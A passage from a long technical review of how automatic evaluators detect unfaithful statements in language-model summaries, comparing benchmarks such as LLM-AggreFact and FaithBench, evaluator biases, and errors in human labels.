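| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries | | 56% (best evaluator) | 66–79% |

An evaluator can therefore be almost perfect on artificial errors and close to guessing on real ones. The last row shows that training on real errors doesn't fully solve this, because what the evaluators learned from BBC summaries barely carried over to the other news collection. The best BBC result came from an evaluator trained on labels marking the exact words at fault, rather than one label per summary.

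These results count against crude edits more than against artificial data in general. Tang and colleagues also trained evaluators on artificial examples, but they changed the source instead of the claim. In one of their two methods, GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact in a claim, which support the fact only when combined. It then writes a document that includes all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produces a second document that no longer supports the claim. Because the same claim is paired with both documents, an evaluator can't tell from its wording alone whether it is supported.

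Tang and colleagues trained an evaluator with 770 million parameters on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from an entailment dataset. It scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Without the artificial examples, it scored 59.9%. They also trained a model on summaries with errors inserted as in SummEdits. That model did worse than chance on claims that require combining two source sentences.

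### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, looked behind the averages on LLM-AggreFact's development set, which is about as large as the test set. They treated the four parts of RAGTruth separately, which makes 14 datasets, and tested five evaluators:

- GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, both prompted for a verdict
- Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a specialised evaluator with 7 billion parameters
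- MiniCheck-FT5, with 770 million
- MiniCheck-RoBERTa, with 355 million

The best two have similar balanced accuracy, 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo. (Averaged over the 14 datasets, the figures are 76.7% and 76.9%, which reverses the order.) To see whether they flag the same claims as unsupported, Godbole and Jia divided the number that both flag by the number that at least one flags:

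$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each evaluator flags 100 claims and 67 of them are the same, agreement is 67/133, or about 50%. Agreement was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Researchers studying the same system may therefore see quite different errors depending on which evaluator they use.

Some disagreement between imperfect evaluators is unavoidable. Suppose that 20% of claims are unsupported, and that each evaluator catches 65% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 28% of the claims that either one flagged. Agreement on 50% would mean that they share many of their mistakes.

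Balanced accuracy can't reveal such differences, because an evaluator can lose ten points on supported claims and gain ten on unsupported ones without any change in its average. Godbole and Jia's error rates include two clear cases:

| Dataset and evaluator | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo | 96.3% | 40.7% | 68.5% |
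| Interview summaries, MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.9% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8% |
| ExpertQA, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0% |

On the interview summaries (TofuEval-MediaSum), a summarisation model can appear mostly faithful or mostly unfaithful, depending on the evaluator. Annotators found at least one unsupported sentence in 49% of one model's summaries. The figure was 19% when GPT-4-turbo judged the summaries and 79% when MiniCheck-RoBERTa did.

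No fixed correction would solve this, because an evaluator's bias changes with the material. GPT-4-turbo detected 41% of the unsupported claims about interviews but 86% of those in FactCheck-GPT. Godbole and Jia had more success setting the threshold with some labelled examples. On RAGTruth's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates of summarisation systems' error rates were off by 3.9 points on average. Setting its threshold to match the known error rate of one system reduced the average error on the others to 1.9 points. Setting it to maximise balanced accuracy raised the error to 14.8 points, probably because balanced accuracy gives the rare unsupported claims as much weight as the common supported ones, so the threshold that maximises it flags many supported claims.

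Comparisons between systems were more reliable than absolute error rates. On average over eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. In these cases the evaluators either found a significant difference that the human labels did not show or missed one that they did, but never reversed one.

### Copied errors and reworded facts

Godbole and Jia also divided the claims into five groups by word overlap, the share of a claim's word pairs that occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low, so they penalised heavy paraphrase.

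Chan and colleagues designed their adversarial summaries to expose this pattern. Here it appears as a correlation in text that nobody edited, which leaves other explanations open. A claim that copies all but one word of the source contains a small error, which is easy to miss even when comparing facts rather than wording. A heavily paraphrased claim often requires an inference, which makes it harder to verify and perhaps harder for people to label correctly. Ramprasad and Wallace's controlled rewording experiments are better evidence that wording itself changes the verdict. Given the correlation, though, the problem probably affects ordinary output as well as text designed to cause it.

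Evaluators that read the source in pieces also have trouble with claims that combine distant passages. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both on full documents and on 500-token pieces. On WiCE, which has the second-longest documents in the collection, splitting the documents lowered the share of supported claims it accepted from 84% to 64% and raised the share of unsupported claims it caught only from 86% to 90%.

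Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, asked how well such surface features work on their own. For summaries they used density, the average length of the stretches that a summary copies from its source. They compared it with FactCC and with DAE, the evaluator that checks grammatical links between words, on human ratings of 16 systems' summaries. Density agreed with the ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC. Both evaluators also followed density more closely than they followed people:

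| Evaluator | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

For replies in conversations, Durmus and colleagues used the reply's length and its perplexity (how hard it is to predict), neither of which takes the preceding conversation into account. On one of three datasets, the two features combined agreed better with human ratings than any purpose-built evaluator did. On the other two, a single feature or the combination did about as well as the best evaluator.

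Density works for summaries because systems that copy more tend to be more faithful, so it should fail when all the systems paraphrase. Durmus and colleagues tested how well density identifies the more faithful of two systems, first on all pairs and then only on pairs of systems that people had rated as highly faithful and that copy little.

| Evaluator | All pairs ranked correctly | Faithful systems that copy little |
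|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer encoder (ELECTRA) | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained not to use density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

For the last row, they gave the evaluator a second task. One part predicts from the encoder's output whether the summary is faithful, and another part tries to predict density from the same output. Training adjusts the encoder to help the first part and hinder the second. If $L_{\text{faithful}}$ and $L_{\text{density}}$ measure the errors of the two parts, the encoder learns to minimise

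$$L_{\text{faithful}} - \lambda L_{\text{density}}$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and the evaluator became better at ranking both groups of systems. The comparison with the row above it is convincing, because only the extra task differs. However, 16 systems form only 120 pairs, the second group has fewer, and 59% is still not far above guessing.

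### How well current evaluators do

LLM-AggreFact has results up to November 2026. The table gives balanced accuracy on the four datasets that consist only of summaries, and the average over the ten original datasets. The averages in the last three rows are recalculated without RAGTruth, which the published averages include.

| Evaluator and year | CNN | XSum | Interviews | Meetings | Ten datasets |
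|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted (2024) | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5, specialised (2024) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, general-purpose (2025) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 82.2 | 76.7 |
| nimble-v4-max, specialised (2026) | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 78.4 |
| GauntletScore, combines three models (2026) | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 78.7 |

The Qwen result comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), which also introduces a small evaluator. Nimble-v4-max is a "decision model", which answers fixed questions with a probability instead of writing text. GauntletScore runs two decision models on questions about each claim. Unless both give a high probability that the source supports the claim, it also runs a general-purpose model. It counts a contradiction only when two of the models agree on it.

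The best average has risen by about three points since 2024, which is very little for this period. Wrong human labels may be lowering all the scores. On ExpertQA, every evaluator in the table scored between 59% and 61%.

Across all eleven datasets, GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 79.51% to 79.45%, which Hobbs and Hinson, who built GauntletScore, describe as a statistical tie. Without AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.6% to 79.8%. AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 unfaithful summaries, so catching one more of them adds 0.9 points to the score on that dataset, and catching ten more would account for GauntletScore's whole advantage there.

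Prompted general-purpose models now seem to do about as well as specialised ones. Hobbs and Hinson gave the general-purpose model in their system a single prompt for each of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, and the full system scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error. They call the general-purpose model a frontier model but don't name it. The two decision models were more lenient, each accepting about 89% of the supported claims and about a third of the unsupported ones.

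FaithBench has no published score for a leading 2026 model, as far as I can tell. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on FaithBench, which by then had 75 passages. They left out doubtful cases by keeping only summaries that annotators had labelled as consistent or unwanted. o3-mini did best, at 68.8%, and reached 84.0% when it was also shown nine other summaries of the same passage with the annotators' marks. The marks show where summaries of that passage tend to go wrong. GPT-4 similarly did better on SummEdits when it was given a verified summary. The method suits a leaderboard that tests new models on the same passages, but it can't help with a new document that has no annotated summaries.

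These weaknesses affect published figures on how often current models hallucinate. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard of October 2026, where hallucination rates ranged between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models of Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. According to Tamber and colleagues, an automatic evaluator produces these rates. If the evaluator shares the bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found, a model that rewords more would seem less faithful than it is. The newer models may really be less faithful, but the leaderboard alone isn't enough to establish that.

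### Checking one claim at a time

One way to look for a small error in a long summary is to split the summary into claims and check each one separately. Tamber and colleagues compared this with checking the whole summary at once. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over FaithBench and three other collections, with the best prompt for each language model.

| Evaluator | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
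|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Splitting helped the small evaluators but hurt the large ones. For the last three models, the prompts also differed between the columns, which may explain part of their losses. Tang and colleagues also found little benefit from splitting the individual sentences of LLM-AggreFact into facts. GPT-4's score rose from 75.3% to 75.6% and their best evaluator's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, while splitting required two to four times as many checks.

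False alarms accumulate when a single rejected claim condemns the summary. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject a faithful summary of ten claims with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Averaging the claims' scores would avoid this but could hide a false claim. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, accept the false alarms. A language model extracts the claims, and a small entailment model compares each claim $c$ with pieces $k$ of the source, which range from the whole document to a sixteenth of it:

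$$\text{score}(c) = \max_k P(k \text{ implies } c) - \max_k P(k \text{ contradicts } c)$$

If any claim scores zero or less, the program flags the whole text. This method outperformed evaluators that use similar amounts of computation on three of four test sets. Oukelmoun and colleagues do not claim that it beats larger systems, and they name a comparison with MiniCheck as the next experiment to run.

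### Other languages

LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench are in English. When Tang and colleagues published LLM-AggreFact in 2024, they knew of no dataset in another language that had human labels of language models' errors and could be used to test an evaluator.

Min, Lee and colleagues have since collected human labels for 1,200 English and 1,050 Chinese summaries (*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, 2025). The sources are 150 English documents, including news, medical papers and meetings, and Chinese translations of them by GPT-4o. Another model flagged doubtful sentences in the translations for native speakers to correct. Three annotators judged each summary sentence after reading a language model's arguments for and against its faithfulness.

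All six large language models wrote less faithful summaries in Chinese than in English, by 5.9 to 8.5 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most faithful in both languages, at 89.4% in English and 82.7% in Chinese. Translating the sources may have caused some of the drop, as with Chan and colleagues' Georgian and Vietnamese results.

These figures measure how well models write summaries, not how well they recognise faithful ones. Min and colleagues also used the labels to test models as evaluators, and found that models were systematically biased when judging their own summaries. Alfano and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-72B is still the broadest evidence on recognising real errors across languages. The model's average was close to the best English averages on LLM-AggreFact, but the test sets differ too much for this to show that evaluators work equally well in every language.

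## How far the human labels can be trusted

An evaluator's score depends on how often it agrees with the human labels, so a wrong label counts against an evaluator that judged the item correctly. Scores on LLM-AggreFact have barely moved since 2024, and bad labels may be one reason. Several teams have re-examined labels in it and in similar collections and found many mistakes, some too lenient and some too harsh, though most of the teams used models to choose which labels to re-examine.

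### One false sentence among several

Most collections have one human label per summary. Under the strict rule, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If a faithful sentence counts as 1 and an unfaithful one as 0, the strict label is the lowest of the sentence values. An annotator who goes by overall impression may behave more like the average. For a three-sentence summary whose second sentence is false,

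$$\min(1,0,1)=0, \qquad \mathrm{mean}(1,0,1)=\tfrac{2}{3}\approx 0.67$$

so the strict annotator rejects it, while one who is content with mostly correct summaries accepts it.

*Averaging Bias* tests whether the human labels correlate more strongly with the minimum or the mean of verdicts on individual sentences. Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged each sentence separately. Of the datasets used, AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-Other are parts of LLM-AggreFact, and AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions. DiverSumm has summaries of reports, scientific papers, news and meetings.

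| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Judges for which the mean fits better | Estimated error rates of the judges | Highest error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 12–16% | 17.5% |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 14–29% | 32.2% |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 13–28% | No limit |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 10–24% | No limit |

On AggreFact-CNN, the two correlations never differ by more than about 0.02, with margins of error near 0.09, so the results don't show whether the annotators followed the averaging rule. Such a small gap doesn't rule it out, because in the paper's simulation the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the rule.

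The last column is there because the minimum is fragile. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence of a faithful three-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0 but the mean only to 0.67. Careless judges could therefore make the mean fit better even if every annotator had been strict. The researchers calculated how often a judge can be wrong before this happens, assuming that it misses errors as often as it raises false alarms. (The judges' prompt told them to reject a sentence when in doubt, so that assumption is doubtful.)

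To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 random summaries per benchmark. All the estimates are below the limits, but the detailed results show that some of their 95% intervals are not, contrary to the main text. On AggreFact-CNN, the intervals of all five judges extend past the limit, with upper ends between 22% and 26%. On AggreFact-Other, at least three of the five do, and the annotator found 54% of the sentences too unclear to label, which left only 28 sentences. The condition may well hold on these two benchmarks, but the check is too small to establish it.

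HaluEval has no such limit and has the narrowest margins, but its labels come from how the summaries were made rather than from annotators, so its result can't show how annotators weigh errors. On AggreFact-Other, the verdicts of two judges fit the labels best under a third rule, which accepts a summary if even one sentence is faithful. Hardly anyone would label summaries that way, so those judges were probably too strict.

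The same pattern could arise without averaging. Suppose each sentence of a three-sentence summary has an 80% chance of being faithful, and an annotator applies the strict rule but notices each false sentence only half the time. The annotator would then catch summaries with two false sentences more often than summaries with one. The labels would correlate at 0.63 with the mean of the sentence verdicts and 0.62 with their minimum, even if those verdicts were perfect. The labels are too lenient either way, but repeating the rule to annotators would help only if they had been averaging.

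### Reading the suspicious summaries

The researchers found stronger evidence than the correlations by reading the summaries. They took summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence or sentences, and checked those sentences against the source. They confirmed 24 of 27 as unfaithful in HaluEval, 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other, 10 of 13 in AggreFact-CNN and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm. One summary has Barcelona six points clear, whereas in the source the manager is six games from winning the title. Some of the other errors are text left over from the website, such as an invitation to click for Manchester United news. A few are debatable, such as a HaluEval sentence counted as unfaithful because it quotes, in the third person, the journalist who wrote the article.

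All five judges flagged at least one of the same sentences in 14% of the HaluEval summaries labeled faithful and 40% of those in AggreFact-Other, but only 2% of those in AggreFact-CNN. Requiring all five to agree misses any error that even one judge overlooked. The 25 AggreFact-CNN summaries are more informative because they were chosen at random and the annotator couldn't see their labels. Seven of them (28%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 48%) mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, whereas only 10% of the summaries in the test set are labeled "unfaithful".

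Labels on single sentences have the same weakness. The researchers split sentences from two other collections into smaller claims, and all five judges flagged a claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one collection and 9.8% in the other. A manual check of 20 such sentences confirmed nine errors. One sentence said sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, but according to the source it stood at 40%, up from 32% a year earlier.

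### Wrong labels and unclear ones

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated wrong labels from items with no clear answer. They drew 1,749 claims from 14 collections, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, after discarding claims that a model flagged as impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing indicates what "this" is. Four language models then checked each claim. If a model's verdict differed from the label and GPT-4o-mini rated that model's reasoning as sound on three separate criteria, two of the researchers read the item.

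The readers reviewed 344 items this way. The label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. The readers agreed with each other on only 52.4% of the items at first, and they went back over many of the rest to correct their own mistakes.

In 38% of the ambiguous cases, the largest group, the source is incomplete or indirect. For example, a claim may give someone's full name when the source doesn't. Another 30% have wording with more than one reasonable reading. In 20%, the answer depends on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. Most of the others are about precision, such as whether "1000" is faithful to "1000.3".

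Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items raised every model's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1 went from 72.7 to 85.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 76.0 to 86.0. The specialised evaluator Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and fell from second to fifth among nine.

Many of the corrections changed labels from unsupported to supported, the opposite of those in *Averaging Bias*. Seo and colleagues' sample from AggreFact-CNN began with 47 claims labelled unsupported and ended with 21. This may be partly because older ratings were converted into yes-or-no labels. In SummEval, which supplies much of AggreFact-CNN, three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the converted label is "faithful" only if all three gave a 5.

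An evaluator that agreed with every corrected label in that sample, excluding the ambiguous items, would have a balanced accuracy of at most about 79% against the original labels. GauntletScore's 76.5% on the AggreFact-CNN test set is not far below that. The comparison is rough because Seo and colleagues filtered their sample and balanced the labels. For the same reason, they warn against assuming that 16% of the items in the full collections are mislabeled or ambiguous.

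Annotators can also be too harsh without any conversion. In *Real-World Summarization*, the study of hotel texts, only 24% of the annotators passed an attention check. Experts reviewed a sample of the passages that annotators had marked as errors and found nothing wrong in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that annotators marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the source.

### Settling disputes between models and labels

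In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-judged the items on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human label did not all agree. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each item, with access to the human label and both models' explanations, and then discussed their differences.

QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries, had 41 such conflicts. The published percentages imply that 22 labels changed, 16 from faithful to unfaithful and 6 the other way. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

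The team reviewed the first 100 of 242 conflicts among SummEval's 1,600 summaries and changed 78 labels, 56 of them to unfaithful. GPT-5 Mini gained 2.3 points and Gemini 3.8, but these figures are partly extrapolated from the reviewed conflicts.

SummEval's corrections are consistent with those of Seo and colleagues once the proportion of faithful to unfaithful labels is taken into account. If the unreviewed conflicts resemble the reviewed ones, about 10% of SummEval's faithful labels and about 18% of its unfaithful labels are wrong. Most corrections change a label from faithful to unfaithful only because SummEval has over four times as many faithful labels. In a sample with equal numbers of each, like Seo and colleagues', most corrections would change a label from unfaithful to faithful.

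### Whether this procedure favours the models

Atasoy and colleagues changed labels only where a model had objected. If both models and the label share a mistake, nobody looks at it, whereas any change to a label that both models dispute raises both their scores. Models can therefore gain from the procedure even if the new labels are no better than the old ones. Suppose the team had settled the 41 conflicts in QAGS-C by tossing a coin. Both models agreed with the label on the other 194 summaries, so each would have had an expected accuracy of

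$$\frac{194 + 41/2}{235} \approx 91.3\%$$

GPT-5 Mini actually scored 90.2%, slightly lower than that. Gemini scored 96.2%, well above it, so the adjudicators clearly favoured Gemini's verdicts. But the rise in scores can't by itself show that benchmarks underestimate models.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. Retesting only the patients on whom the two tests disagree is called discrepancy analysis. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that this method is usually not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

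The adjudicators may also have been swayed by the models' explanations. They accepted 16 of the 17 objections in which a model claimed to have found an error in a summary labelled faithful, but only 6 of the 24 in which a model defended a summary labelled unfaithful. Perhaps errors are hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points them out, or perhaps a confident explanation makes a doubtful error look real. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The models' own verdicts also counted as two of the five votes when the adjudicators couldn't agree.

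Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, offer some support for the kinder explanation. They had a model propose as many errors as it could in summaries from an older collection, then checked each proposal themselves. Of 500 summaries labelled faithful, they found errors in 128 and, judging by the numbers, dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide. A second annotation of 150 examples agreed with the first 88% of the time. However, the search could only make labels stricter, because nobody asked the model to defend the summaries.

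Seo and colleagues were more careful in that they left the four models that had raised the objections out of the ranking. But the remaining large models may still resemble those four, and the specialised evaluator gained least. The selection of items also explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous ones, which Seo and colleagues found unintuitive. An item could be classed as ambiguous only if a strong model had disputed its label, so another strong model was bound to dispute many of the same labels.

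The corrections may still be right. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6% to 21% of the items in existing datasets. When a model disagreed with a label with over 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so models are good at finding labels worth checking. To measure how accurate the models are, the checkers would also need to re-read a random sample of the undisputed items, without seeing the labels or the models' explanations.

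### Statements that need outside knowledge

For some statements, careful annotators disagree because the instructions don't settle how much a reader may be assumed to know. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark called VeriGray that gives these statements a category of their own. It has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. With $D$ for the source document and $E$ for knowledge about the world, a sentence $s$ is "out-dependent" if

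$$D \not\models s \quad\text{and}\quad D \cup E \models s$$

Some summary sentences follow from the source only in combination with outside knowledge, which doesn't include knowledge of the language. The summary that replaced a golfer's green jacket with a Masters win is an example, because a reader has to know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. Annotators had to cite a web page that supplied the outside knowledge.

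On average, annotators labeled 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful, about 9% out-dependent, and under 1% ambiguous in their wording. Where they draw the line between these categories can matter more for a single model than it does on average. They labeled 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful and another 16% out-dependent or ambiguous. A stricter annotator could agree with them on every fact and still count both groups as errors, which would put GPT-5's error rate at 22%.

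The category is broader than the golf example suggests. A sentence that follows from outside knowledge alone also follows from outside knowledge combined with the source, so any true statement that the source lacks would qualify. The category would therefore include both the interpretation of a green jacket and an unrelated fact that the summariser happened to know, though many readers would accept only the first.

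Models rarely recognise this category and most often call such sentences faithful. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also found that models tend to accept correct information that the source doesn't contain. But what a model accepts can depend on the prompt. On Seo and colleagues' knowledge-dependent items, o1 accepted 84% of the claims when given only instructions and 53% after seeing nine worked examples. Some apparent detection failures may therefore reflect a different standard for what outside knowledge a reader may use.

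### True context that human writers add

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that checking summaries against the source alone is unfair to human writers, who often add true background on purpose. To test this, the researchers split human and machine summaries into claims and had GPT-5.4 check them, first against the source alone and then against the source and the web. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, 68.9% of the human claims passed the first check, compared with 72.4% to 75.2% for the five models. With web evidence, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets.

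Of the five datasets, this happened only on SciNews. On the other four, human summaries scored about six points above the models' average even when the source was the only evidence. The problem seems limited to tasks that call for explanation, and the SciNews prompt did invite the models to explain technical terms.

A summary that adds a true fact missing from its source is still unfaithful, so labelling it unfaithful is not an error. Whether the addition matters depends on what the summary is for. Problems arise when faithfulness labels are used to measure factual correctness, or the reverse. Valjakka and colleagues found that when strict faithfulness labels are used as a substitute for factual correctness in question answering, most of the resulting mistakes are false alarms. Using a more capable model as the labeller did not reliably reduce them.

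### What editing settles, and what it doesn't

Deliberately adding an error to a summary avoids several of these problems. Nobody has to find the error, so annotators can't overlook it and averaging their labels can't hide it. Background that the original writer added appears in both versions, so it can't favour either. As with the pairs in BUMP, the comparison is still valid if the original has a flaw.

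The judging format is less forgiving. Let $s$ be the share of original summaries that are already unfaithful, and $h$ the share of edits that turn out to be harmless. An evaluator that made no mistakes would have a balanced accuracy of only

$$\frac{(1-s)+(1-h)}{2} = 1-\frac{s+h}{2}$$

If 10% of the original summaries are flawed and 6% of the edits are harmless, an evaluator that makes no errors would score 92% when judging summaries one at a time. It would score 97% when choosing between the original and edited versions, because it would have to guess only when the edit is harmless, and half of those guesses would be right.

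The original summaries are often flawed. Laban and colleagues rejected 42% of the summaries they considered for SummEdits, some for bad writing, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in a quarter of the summaries they re-checked. The question of how much outside knowledge to allow also comes up again whenever an edit adds something true or replaces a word with one that a knowledgeable reader would treat as equivalent. For example, a football fan would accept changing "Manchester United" to "the Red Devils", but a reader who doesn't know the nickname would see an unsupported claim.

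Checking can remove most of these cases, but it tends to remove difficult items along with bad ones. Laban and colleagues dropped the borderline edits, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 examples. Chan and colleagues' labels are probably more reliable than most, at least if their published example is typical. Each unfaithful summary would then contain three or four false words, so a small error in the faithful one would rarely change which is better.
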